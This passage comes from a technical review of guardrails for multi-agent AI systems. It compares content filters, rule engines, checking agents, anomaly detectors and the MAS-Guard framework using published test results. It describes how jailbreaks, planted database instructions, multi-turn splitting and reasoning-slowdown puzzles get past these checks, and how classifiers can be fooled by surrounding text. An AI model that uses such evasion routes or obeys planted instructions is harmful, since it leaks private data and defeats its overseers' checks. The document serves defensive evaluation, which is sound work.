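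Other current classifiers vary in how far they let developers use their own criteria. *OwlSight* (2026), a study of ways to monitor models' reasoning, could give its own criteria to gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, but tested Qwen3Guard with its fixed categories. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3Guard received a written policy as background text and still used its own categories. A developer who pastes house rules into Qwen3Guard's input may therefore wrongly believe that the classifier enforces them.

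With a classifier that does follow a policy, the kettle shop could write a rule such as "Flag any repair advice that tells a customer to bypass a safety device". The classifier might then catch the fuse email from its text alone. The shop would have to think of the rule beforehand, and it should also test the rule on harmless messages that resemble the forbidden advice, such as "Which fuse goes in the plug?"

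Different agents may need different rules. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the developer choose the categories and the threshold for each request, while Qwen3Guard offers only a strict and a loose mode. With OpenGuardrails, a shop could let its research agent read angry customer reviews but forbid its support agent to write anything similar.

### What the hosts filter

Microsoft's filters rate the severity of text in each of their four main categories as safe, low, medium or high, and by default they block medium and high. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, so a support agent could send that sentence to a customer without triggering the default filter. Microsoft has trained and tested its text filters in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others.

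According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry platform, any customer can make the four main filters stricter or set them to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it.

The optional filters have different defaults:

| Filter | Default |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts by the user | On |
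| Known copyrighted text and public code in answers | On |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Off |
| Personal information in answers | Off |
| Agreement with source documents | Off |

These defaults suit a chatbot better than an agent. They check the user's messages for attempts to manipulate the model, but not the web pages it reads. To use the filter for hidden instructions, the developer has to turn it on and mark which parts of the prompt come from documents.

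A developer can also specify a different filter configuration in each call, which overrides the one on the model deployment. The kettle shop could therefore apply stricter settings to the support agent than to the research agent even if both used the same model. But a mistake in the shop's code could replace a strict filter with a lenient one.

Google likewise lets customers set thresholds for its safety filters. But Google Cloud warns that its safety classifiers do not run when an input or output exceeds the model's length limit. This matters for agents because stored messages, web pages and tool results can make a prompt very long.

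Microsoft says content filtering is unavailable for some types of model in its catalogue, so developers have to check the particular model as well as the host. Developers who run a model on their own computers can add an open classifier such as Llama Guard, but they have to connect it to the framework themselves.

### Three hosts compared

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three cloud platforms as they were before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI systems and could benefit from showing that built-in filters are inadequate. Unit 42 does not name the platforms, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

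The researchers used the same language model on every platform and set all filters to their strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in earlier tests. In a separate run, they turned off the input filters to test the output filters. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Harmful answers blocked at output (of 14) |
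|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 8 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also 125 more harmless prompts, so its strictness added very little protection. It wrongly blocked 95 maths questions, which suggests a specific fault in its filter as well as a low threshold. Unit 42's figures for Platform 1 are inconsistent. They list 65 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Even if the filter blocked all seven, it would have stopped only 59 percent of the jailbreaks.

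Most jailbreaks that got past the input filters used role play, such as asking the model to answer as a character in a story. The output results come from only 14 answers, too few to rank the platforms with confidence.

The commercial interest doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since Platform 2 did well on every measure. But the tests didn't use the default settings, so a developer who keeps the defaults should expect fewer wrongful blocks and more missed attacks. The platforms may also have changed considerably since early 2025.

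### Why agents are harder to filter

One customer request can pass through a filter many times. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.6 percent of inputs, as Platform 2's did, and each of the kettle shop's seven calls carries that risk independently, the filter will block about 4 percent of harmless requests at least once. At Platform 3's rate, the figure would be 63 percent, though the shop's would probably be lower because its customers seldom ask about algebra.

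Agents also exchange a lot of code and structured data, and Unit 42 found that classifiers could mistake ordinary code for an attack. All seven harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked at input were requests to review code. Classifiers can also mistake a dangerous command for a safe one. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on a computer. The danger lies in what the command does, but Llama Guard's verdict depends on the surrounding text, so a message that calls the command routine cleaning could make it look harmless.

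Llama Guard has separate instructions for judging users and agents, but messages between agents don't fit clearly into either category. When a manager agent asks a research agent a question, the message is both the manager's output and the research agent's input, so the developer has to decide which instructions apply to each internal message.

Harm can also build up over several harmless-looking steps. Someone might ask the shop's agents for a list of customers who bought expensive espresso machines, then for their addresses, and finally which of them have asked the shop to hold deliveries while they are on holiday. A shop could have an ordinary reason for each request, but a burglar could use the combined answers to choose which houses to rob. A classifier that checks one message at a time cannot connect the requests.

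*Unsafer in Many Turns* tested agents with tools by splitting harmful tasks into a series of messages, and found that the agents became substantially less safe. The experiment concerned the agents' own behaviour, but a classifier that checks each message separately would face the same problem. It would need the earlier messages, which make the text longer and less like the single exchanges that Llama Guard learned from.

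### Tests on agent transcripts

*AgentDoG* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested classifiers on 500 invented transcripts, half of them unsafe. The transcripts averaged about nine turns and together used 1,575 tools. A transcript counted as unsafe if the agent did anything unsafe, even if its final answer was harmless.

The counts below follow from the percentages that the laboratory reported.

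| Model | Unsafe transcripts caught (of 250) | Safe transcripts wrongly flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 17 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 27 | 0 |
| PolyGuard | 219 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 244 | 44 |
| Qwen3 4B, a general model | 132 | 74 |
| AgentDoG, trained from Qwen3 4B | 239 | 25 |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard missed unsafe steps in the middle of a transcript, partly because they normally judge the last message in a conversation. Running them after every step would probably catch more. Neither flagged any safe transcripts, which suggests that a lower threshold might also help. PolyGuard caught far more unsafe transcripts, but it also flagged 40 percent of the safe ones.

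AgentDoG had an advantage because the laboratory wrote the test with the same process it used for AgentDoG's training data, although with different tools. GPT-5.2 probably had an advantage too, since it was one of the four models that first labelled the transcripts. People checked all the transcripts on which those models disagreed, but only a fifth of the rest.

Results on two older tests suggest that these advantages do not fully explain AgentDoG's lead. On R-Judge, Llama Guard 4 caught 56 percent of unsafe transcripts and the same AgentDoG model caught 98 percent. On ASSE-Safety, they caught 28 and 77 percent. AgentDoG also beat the general model it was built from on both tests, so training on transcripts seems to help beyond the laboratory's own test.

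Classifiers can also miss unsafe instructions before an agent acts. *SafePro* (2026) covers unsafe tasks in professional work, such as finance and property. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5 percent of them and Qwen3Guard 10.9 percent. The detection rate of gpt-oss-safeguard ranged from 30.3 percent in government work to 83.3 percent in the information sector, so a classifier can be much weaker than its average in the field where a developer needs it. GPT-5 mini, a general model, caught 88.4 percent of the unsafe instructions when it was given definitions of the safety categories and only had to judge the instructions. The two classifiers' specialised training may therefore be a disadvantage when recognising harm requires professional knowledge.

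Judging a finished transcript is also different from stopping the next action. *StepGuard* (2026) confirms that content classifiers generally struggle with agents. It also found that AgentDoG's 4B model judged whole transcripts better than the general model it was trained from, but judged individual steps worse. StepGuard presents a rival guard, which reached 84.8 percent accuracy on individual steps in its developers' own tests. The step-level result matters more for the kettle shop, because a check has to judge the email before the tool sends it.

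## Rules, checking agents and detectors that watch the conversation

Content classifiers look for text that is harmful in itself, but an agent can refund the wrong customer or show a clerk a patient's diagnosis without writing anything offensive. Researchers have designed three other families of guardrail: fixed rules, agents that check other agents, and detectors that use the pattern of messages to find suspect agents. Rules are by far the fastest, but somebody has to foresee each risk. A checking agent can work from a policy in plain English, though it may take about as long as the agent it checks. The detectors have done well mostly in groups of agents that debate the same question, and the kettle shop's agents don't work that way.

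### Rules: AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but one day there may be another Bob, such as a new employee. This rule guards against paying the wrong one:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
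trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
- **Condition:** the recipient is not a verified family member (the exclamation mark means "not").
- **Enforcement:** the software pauses and asks the user to approve or cancel the transfer.

A rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider. The software plugs into LangChain's agent loop and can check rules before a tool runs, after it returns a result and when the agent finishes.

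`is_to_family_member` is a function that somebody has to write in ordinary code. If it only compares first names, the new employee still gets the money.

A rule works well for facts that a program can look up, such as a recipient, an amount or a file name, but not for judging whether repair advice is dangerous. The kettle shop could block every email that contains both "bridge" and "fuse", but the support agent might word the advice differently. The rule would also block a warning never to bridge the fuse.

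Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot or drive a car. For the coding agent, they wrote 25 rules, one for each kind of risk in a public test with 750 dangerous instructions. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 percent. The researchers report more than 90 percent, but their counts match that figure only if two kinds of fault are excluded, which the agent's code turned out not to contain.

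The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules were also much weaker against some risks than others. They flagged only 3 of the 25 programs that used side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through the time a calculation takes.

The robot agent did better. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A single rule, which allows the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 of the hazards. All the simulated driving scenarios also ended without a violation. But the researchers wrote their coding rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are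 weak evidence of how well rules work against risks that nobody has thought of.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, which would save developers a lot of work. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robot, about 96 percent of the alarms its rules raised were correct, but they caught only 71 percent of the hazards.

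Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One protected only the configuration files named in its examples, and another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

AgentSpec's main advantage is speed. Checking the conditions in its rules took about 1 millisecond for the robot, whose tasks took about 10 seconds, and about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks took about 25 seconds. If a rule requires a person's approval, the delay depends on how soon that person answers.

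### A checking agent: GuardAgent

A developer can also write the policy in ordinary language and have a model apply it. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. Its model writes a short program for each case, and the program's result determines whether the action may go ahead, whereas the safety agents that Domkundwar and colleagues tested simply give an opinion.

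One of their tests involves a hospital agent that answers questions by searching patient databases. Doctors, nurses and administrative staff may each see different data. Suppose an administrator asks whether a certain patient has received any diagnoses:

1. The hospital agent writes a program that searches the patient and diagnosis databases. GuardAgent receives this program, the question, the administrator's role and the hospital's written access policy.
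2. GuardAgent's model writes a plan: find the user's role, list the databases that this role may use, list those that the hospital agent's program uses, and compare the two lists.
3. The model turns the plan into Python code. It can call a ready-made function for the comparison, and it sees one or more worked examples from earlier cases.
4. The software runs the code. The diagnosis database is not on the administrator's list, so GuardAgent denies the request and names the forbidden data.

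In this test, GuardAgent only withheld the answer after the hospital agent had already run its search. That is early enough when the agent is answering a question, but a check on payments would have to run before the agent calls the payment tool.

Xiang and colleagues built two test sets. EICU-AC has 316 hospital requests, 162 of which GuardAgent should deny. Mind2Web-SC has 200 tasks for an agent that uses websites, and half of them break at least one of six rules, such as no hiring a car without a driving licence. The table gives results with GPT-4, except for Llama Guard 3, a classifier with its own model. "Full reasons" is the share of forbidden requests that the system denied while naming all the forbidden data or broken rules.

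| Safeguard | Hospital: correct decisions | Hospital: full reasons | Web: correct decisions | Web: full reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | – | 51.0% | – |
| Policy in the agent's own instructions | 81.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 as a judge, without code | 97.5% | 67.9% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Llama Guard did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because it checks for harmful content, not whether a particular user may see certain data or take a certain action. Putting the policy in the hospital agent's own instructions unexpectedly impaired the agent so much that it correctly answered only 3.2 percent of the questions it was allowed to answer.

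The simple GPT-4 judge almost matched GuardAgent's decisions in the hospital test, so code adds little if the operator only needs a yes or no. But the judge often got the details wrong. In one case, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses were not allowed to use, and the judge added it to the nurse's list of permitted databases. Code can't make this mistake if it compares correct lists of the required and permitted databases.

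GuardAgent's program runs exactly as written, but the model that writes it can misunderstand the request, so GuardAgent can still get a list wrong or miss the rule that applies. With GPT-4, it let through 20 of the 100 forbidden web actions. It had the most trouble with a rule that restricts searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries, because it did not always connect the request with the rule.

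Xiang and colleagues also report that GuardAgent never interfered with permitted tasks, which fits the results with GPT-4 but not those with Llama 3.3 70B. GuardAgent made more correct decisions on the web tasks with Llama (93 percent) than with GPT-4, but judging by the accuracy of its alarms, it wrongly denied 8 of the 100 permitted actions.

GuardAgent was slower than the simple judge and took about as long as the agent it was checking. Its code seldom failed to run, but when it did, each repair attempt took another 15 to 18 seconds. Without the ready-made functions and examples, accuracy on the hospital test fell to 90.8 percent, and 29 of the 316 programs failed at first.

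A developer therefore has to supply more than a policy. *AgentSpec* criticises GuardAgent for requiring manual work for each new agent, though AgentSpec's conditions also need new code for each field. The remaining difference is that GuardAgent's model can handle requests with unanticipated wording, while an AgentSpec condition returns only what its code can work out.

### Finding a suspect agent: G-Safeguard

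Rules and checking agents normally examine one action at a time. A detector can instead analyze a whole conversation to identify which agent is behaving strangely. It treats the system as a graph, with each agent as a node and each message as a link from sender to receiver. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), most methods for detecting attacks on agent systems use such graphs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, run such a detector at the end of each round of conversation:

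1. A small language model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A graph neural network, which is a model that works on nodes and links, combines each agent's numbers with those of the messages it received. The result depends on what the agent wrote and on who told it what.
3. The network gives each agent a score *s* and converts it into a probability of attack, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). A score of 0 means 50 percent, and a score of 2 means about 88 percent.
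4. The software cuts the outgoing links of the suspects. They can still receive messages, but in the next round nobody receives theirs.

The researchers labelled the attackers in a set of conversations and trained the network to recognise attackers from these examples. All the conversations came from systems running on GPT-4o mini, but the researchers also used the detector on systems running on other models.

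They tested five models in four arrangements, including a chain and a star (where all the agents communicate through a central one). The attacks gave some agents misleading instructions, malicious tools or false memories. The table shows the share of agents that behaved maliciously or wrongly in selected tests.

| Test | At the start | After three rounds, no detector | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
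|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, GPT-4o mini, chain | 19.6% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Misleading instructions, DeepSeek-V3, star | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Malicious tool, GPT-4o mini, chain | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| Malicious tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

In the first three tests, the detector kept the share close to its starting level, so it stopped most of the spread. With the detector, the share after three rounds was lower in 90 of the 100 combinations of model, arrangement and test, the same in two and higher in eight. Four of those eight were the malicious-tool tests with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the share was higher with the detector in every arrangement. A developer who switches models should therefore test the detector again.

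G-Safeguard also worked on much larger groups than the eight-agent systems it was trained on. It reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 50.8 to 11.5 percent in a group of 65 and from 22.8 to 2.2 percent in a group of 80. Few companies have systems this large, but a person could hardly follow a conversation among 80 agents.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard can only limit an attack after it has misled some agents. That would be too late in the kettle shop, where the fuse advice passes from the research agent to the manager to the support agent, which sends the email before a second round of conversation begins.

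### A detector without labelled attacks: GUARDIAN

Collecting and labelling attacks takes work, and new attacks may look different from the collected ones. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) avoids the need for labelled attacks by looking for anything unusual. Its detector compresses the record of the conversation and then tries to rebuild it. Unusual messages are rebuilt less accurately than common patterns, and the size of the error is the agent's anomaly score.

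In a simplified example, two numbers represent each message. The detector rebuilds an ordinary message, (0.9, 0.1), as (0.8, 0.2), and the squared differences add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It rebuilds an odd message, (0.1, 0.9), as (0.6, 0.4), which gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The larger error makes the agent that sent the odd message the suspect. The real system uses many more numbers and also measures how well it has rebuilt the links between agents.

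In one test case, four agents work on a maths problem. They disagree in the first round, and GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score, which is the attacker. The other three still disagree, so it removes a second agent, which has made an honest mistake. The remaining two agree on the correct answer, 8.

Zhou and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with several other methods, including DyLAN and Inspector. DyLAN selects the most useful agents and ends the discussion once they agree. Inspector is a checking agent that reads the others' messages and rewrites any that seem wrong. The table shows the share of questions that a four-agent group using GPT-4o answered correctly when one agent was an attacker.

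| Method | General knowledge | Maths | Fact-checking | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without a defence | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% | 8 |
| Inspector | 38.6% | 44.7% | 22.9% | 16 |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% | about 4 |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% | about 4 |

GUARDIAN saves calls because an agent it has removed no longer takes part. GUARDIAN scores only about one to two points higher than DyLAN, which has no special defence against attacks. Each figure comes from 100 questions run three times, so a gap that small may be due to chance. Much of GUARDIAN's advantage over the ordinary debate may therefore come from dropping unhelpful agents and stopping early.

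Inspector doubled the number of calls and did much worse than no defence on the general knowledge questions. One possible reason is that its instructions told it to act as the police and warned that "vicious agents" might be present, which could easily lead a model to rewrite correct answers. The result covers only one checking agent with one prompt, so it does not show that GuardAgent would fail in the same way.

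GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 67 to 95 percent, depending on the type of question and the problem. Larger groups could be harder to protect. In a maths test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2 percent with four agents to 45.5 percent with seven. A simpler version that looked only at the current round reached 53.2 percent with seven agents.

Removing the agent that differs from the rest makes sense when all the agents answer the same question and most are right. If three agents repeat a false claim, the fourth may look suspicious because it is correct. The agents in the kettle shop also have different jobs, so their messages should differ. If a detector removed the research agent, the others could no longer look anything up.

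G-Safeguard tested agents with different roles, and its detector identified attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy. But even a low false alarm rate adds up across agents. If a detector wrongly flags each honest agent in 5 percent of rounds, a system with three honest agents will lose at least one in about 14 percent of rounds.

### Training the agent on simulated risks

A developer can also change the agent itself. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSafe, a method that trains a model on dangerous situations generated by other models. The safeguard is then part of the model rather than a guardrail around it.

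Suppose an agent can open files and post on social media, and the harm to avoid is a leak of private information. AutoSafe creates a training example as follows:

1. A model writes a user request, such as to post the contents of a file called `tweets.txt`.
2. Another model plays the part of the tools. It invents a file that contains private information.
3. The agent proposes to post the file, and an evaluator marks this action as unsafe.
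4. A further model explains the problem, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts its action or it runs out of attempts.
5. The situation and the safe action become a training example.

No real data leaks, since the file and the website exist only in the simulation. Zhou and colleagues generated 500 user requests this way and trained four open models on the resulting examples. The share of risky situations that the models handled safely rose by about 45 percentage points on average. On what the researchers call real-world tasks, the reported improvement was 28.91 percent.

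Qwen2.5 7B's score on one test, for example, rose from 32 to 74 percent. Adding safety requirements to the model's prompt had raised the score only to 36 percent, and making the model reconsider each action had lowered it to 26 percent. Reconsidering helped the two Llama models considerably, so a self-check can help or harm depending on the model.

These are large gains, but each of the two main test sets has only 50 situations, and the researchers created both with the same method as the training data. Even the best model on one of these sets, GLM-4 9B, acted unsafely in 11 of the 50 situations. The score counts only safe actions, so a model could presumably do well by refusing to do much. A developer would need to test the trained model on ordinary tasks, especially since training for agent work can weaken refusals.

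### What each approach needs and costs

| Approach | What somebody must prepare | What it catches | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A rule for each risk and code for its conditions | Actions that meet a stated condition | A few milliseconds, unless a person must approve | Writing and updating the rules |
| GuardAgent | A written policy, example cases and useful functions | Breaches of the policy | About as long as the agent's own task | At least two model calls per check |
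| G-Safeguard | Conversations with labelled attackers | Agents that resemble known attackers | Acts only after a round ends | Training data, and the loss of wrongly flagged agents |
| GUARDIAN | No labelled attacks | Agents that differ from the rest | Acts only after a round ends | The loss of agents that are unusual but correct |
| AutoSafe | A list of harms and tools for the simulation | Situations similar to the simulated ones | None | Training, and a model that the developer can train |

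The number of checks greatly affects how many model calls a request takes. GuardAgent makes two calls for each check, one for the plan and one for the code. If the kettle shop checked only the email before sending it, the request would take nine calls instead of seven. If it checked the output of every call, the request would take 21.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can overload checks that depend on a model's reasoning.

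None of these approaches would reliably stop the fuse email if the shop installed it as is. The manager and the support agent repeat the research agent's claim, so a detector might find three agents in agreement. GuardAgent could enforce a policy such as "Send repair advice only if the maker has published it", but the support agent's records name the maker as the source. An agent trained with AutoSafe would have the same misleading information, and the risks simulated in its training might not include bad repair advice.

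With the structured handoffs that Reid and colleagues recommend, a rule could check that the cited web page belongs to the maker. The support agent will have reworded the advice, so the shop could have a checking agent compare the email with that page.

The shop could enforce its limits on refunds and email addresses with written rules, without a model's judgment. These rules would add almost no delay, and an employee could read them to see exactly what they block.

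## A guardrail for the whole system: MAS-Guard

Most of the guardrails described so far check one kind of input or output, such as the user's message, a tool call or the final answer. *MAS-Guard*, which researchers at Oracle published in October 2026, combines fixed rules with model-based checks and applies them inside agents and to the messages between agents. In Oracle's own tests, it reduced the share of successful attacks from about 30 percent to 4–9 percent, and the agents did almost as well on harmless tasks as without it.

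More than half of the attack cases behind those figures target a single agent, so the figures are limited evidence about multi-agent systems. On the multi-agent cases alone, the attack success rate with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra fell from about 14 to 5 percent. None of the tests scored hateful, violent or self-harm text, so they don't measure whether MAS-Guard would stop a system from producing it.

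### Checks inside an agent

The local part of MAS-Guard attaches to the hooks that a framework provides around an agent's work. It runs three checks, each a prompt to Google's Gemma 4 26B, regardless of which model the agent uses.

- The check on user messages looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions, reveal hidden ones or talk the agent out of its safety rules. MAS-Guard blocks any message that fails.
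- The check on tool results looks for text that gives the agent orders, such as a web page that tells it to reveal a password. MAS-Guard blocks the result before the agent reads it.
- The check on tool calls asks whether the action fits what the user wanted. If it does not, MAS-Guard asks the user to confirm. It skips calls to tools that the developer has marked as read-only.

All three let unclear cases through. Oracle's researchers had a coding agent improve the prompts using 2,200 examples from other test sets, allowing at most one false alarm per 100 harmless cases.

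The forum post in the kettle case would probably pass the check on tool results, since it gives bad advice to kettle owners rather than orders to the research agent. Sending the email would also pass, because the customer wanted a reply.

### Charters, routes and responses

Between agents, MAS-Guard relies on two documents that the developer writes. One is a charter, which describes a single role. It states the agent's objective, the message formats it may receive and send, the kinds of content that must not appear, and the capabilities it may use, such as internet access or running code. It can also list allowed and forbidden topics in plain English. Agents with the same role can share a charter.

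The control plane is a configuration file for the whole system. It links each agent to its charter and lists which agents may message which others. The kettle shop could allow messages between the manager and each of the other two agents, but none directly from the research agent to the support agent. The shop would also have to decide what happens to messages on routes the file does not mention.

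Ordinary code checks the routes, formats and capabilities. A model judges whether a message fits the topics in the charters of its sender and receiver.

Each check only reports whether it has found a violation. The developer decides in advance which response follows:

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The message or action goes ahead |
| Reflect | The agent receives an explanation of the problem and can correct itself |
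| Confirm | The action waits until the user approves it |
| Block | The software does not deliver the message or run the tool |

If several checks call for different responses, the strictest one applies. The software runs the checks itself, so a manager agent can't skip them, as it could in the hand-over design that Domkundwar and colleagues tried. A developer can start in "shadow" mode, in which MAS-Guard records what it would have done but lets everything through. From a week of these records, the kettle shop could count how many legitimate messages its charters would have stopped.

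### A database agent and a notification agent

Oracle's researchers illustrate the design with a company system that looks up statistics about departments and emails a summary to a person the user names. An orchestrator passes the lookup to a database agent and the email to a notification agent. Someone has hidden an instruction in the database to fetch private records and send them to a stranger. The attack would meet these checks in turn:

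1. The database returns its result, including the hidden instruction. The local check reads the result first and should block it.
2. Suppose that check fails and the database agent tries to contact the email service directly. The control plane lists no such route, so the software blocks the message whatever it contains.
3. The database agent instead persuades the orchestrator to pass the private records to the notification agent. This route is allowed, because honest summaries use it too. The notification agent's charter, however, forbids sending anything to a recipient the user has not authorised, so a model has to compare the request with the user's.
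4. The notification agent calls its email tool. The local check asks whether the user wanted an email, which the user did.

The charter is therefore essential in step 3. The last check, in step 4, is not designed to verify the recipient, so it will probably miss an attack that changes only the address. A fixed rule that compares the address with the user's request would be more dependable.

The example resembles an attack on older models in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026). Their database agent could read private data only for users with the right privileges. The attacker, who lacked these privileges, planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question involving that table. Of the five models they tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack.

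They also report the average number of questions it takes before an attack succeeds. This is useful because planted text stays in the database, and every question that reaches it could trigger the attack. If an attack works one time in 500 and employees ask 100 such questions a day, the company can expect a leak about every five days.

### When an outside agent's workings are hidden

Some systems include agents that another company runs. The kettle shop might ask a courier firm's agent to arrange collection of a faulty kettle. MAS-Guard cannot attach its local checks to that agent, but it can still check messages between the two companies. It could stop the shop from sending the customer's full order history when the courier needs only her address, and examine the courier's reply for hidden instructions or forbidden content.

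The shop would not see whether the courier's agent had stored the address, used other tools or obeyed an instruction on a malicious web page. Blocking the agent's reply would not undo an action it had already taken, such as sending a van to the wrong house. The shop's best protection is to send the agent as little information as possible.

### Six tests

Oracle's researchers tested MAS-Guard with GPT-5.6-Terra, Meta's open Muse-Glimmer-30B and SpaceXAI's Grok-4.3. They used six existing collections of attacks and harmless tasks, one of which they had to rebuild.

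| Test | Attack cases | System | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 1,000 | Several agents | The system follows planted instructions, fails at its task or reveals secrets |
| TAMAS | 355 | Several agents | The attacker's tool runs, or a judge finds that the attacker succeeded |
| AgentLeak | 666 | Several agents | Private data appears in an answer, a message or a tool's input or output |
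| OmniLeak | 1,000 | Several agents | Private data leaks, scored from none to all |
| OverThink | 2,324 | One agent | The model spends far longer reasoning than usual |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,270 | One agent | The attacker's tool runs |

In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) plant instructions in an agent's input, its role description or a message on its way to another agent. The harmless tasks cover mathematics, programming, science and medicine, though Oracle used only the first two. The results again show that a system can look safe because it is incompetent. In tests with GPT-4o mini, CAMEL was often the hardest system to attack, but it solved only 14 percent of harmless programming tasks, compared with 51 percent for AutoGen.

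An and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard, the detector that cuts off suspect agents. On programming tasks in AutoGen, it reduced the success rate of hijacking from 93 to 67 percent, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 58 to 40 percent. They attribute this partly to G-Safeguard being designed for groups that choose an answer by majority vote. When agents write a program together, cutting one off can leave part of the program missing.

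TAMAS comes from a paper of the same name by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), who ran attacks on ten older models in AutoGen and CrewAI. They gave CrewAI higher safety scores, the opposite of what Nguyen and Husain found in their university system. But when each system had a central orchestrator, CrewAI's lead came from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. The other six models they ran in both frameworks average 30.9 out of 100 in AutoGen and 30.5 in CrewAI. In the fixed-order arrangement, CrewAI still leads by about five points without Llama. Together, the two studies are poor evidence that either framework is safer in general.

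The test of private data, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), counts it as a leak when one agent tells another something the task does not require, even if no outsider sees it. With older models, such leaks occurred in messages between agents in 68.8 percent of runs but in final answers in only 27.2 percent, so a filter on the final answer alone would miss many of them.

OmniLeak is Oracle's reconstruction of the database attack, because the original code and data were not available at the time. In OverThink, an attacker hides a long puzzle in a document that the model retrieves, and the model wastes time and money on it. An attack succeeds if the model uses at least twice as much reasoning as it does without the puzzle, and at least 256 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process).

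### What MAS-Guard prevented

The first pair of figures in the table comes from *MAS-Guard*. The second pair weights each of the four multi-agent tests by its number of attack cases.

| Model | All six tests, unguarded | All six tests, MAS-Guard | Multi-agent tests, unguarded | Multi-agent tests, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 20.5% | 4.1% |
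| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 38.0% | 13.6% |

For GPT-5.6-Terra, the attack success rate without a guardrail is higher across all six tests combined, mainly because OverThink supplies 35 percent of the cases. MAS-Guard cut the success rate of OverThink's slowdown attacks from 34.5 percent to zero. It prevented roughly 1,470 successful attacks on this model: about 800 slowdowns, 400 from Agent Security Bench and only 270 from the four multi-agent tests.

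By contrast, the slowdown attacks never succeeded against Grok-4.3, so including them lowered its overall attack success rate with or without MAS-Guard. With MAS-Guard, the overall rate was 8.8 percent, but 26.6 percent of attacks in ACIArena and 17.0 percent in AgentLeak still succeeded. These rates would be a serious problem for a developer who chose Grok-4.3 for a multi-agent system.

These results are not comparable with the 7.1 percent pass rate in the audit of 300 generated systems, although even the unguarded rates look much better, because the attacks and probably the models were different.

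### What happened to harmless tasks

MAS-Guard lowered the average score on harmless tasks from 50.0 to 48.4 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 50.7 to 50.2 with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 59.0 to 58.4 with Grok-4.3. Oracle's researchers consider utility preserved if the guarded score stays above the lower end of the unguarded score's margin of error, about two points below the unguarded score. All three results meet that standard.

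However, the agents were not very good at these tasks even without a guardrail. On TAMAS, GPT-5.6-Terra made only 18.7 percent of the necessary tool calls. A guardrail can't make a task fail if the agent would have failed it anyway, so it could do more harm in a system that normally works well. The drop from 50.0 to 48.4 percent is a loss of about 3 in every 100 tasks that succeeded before.

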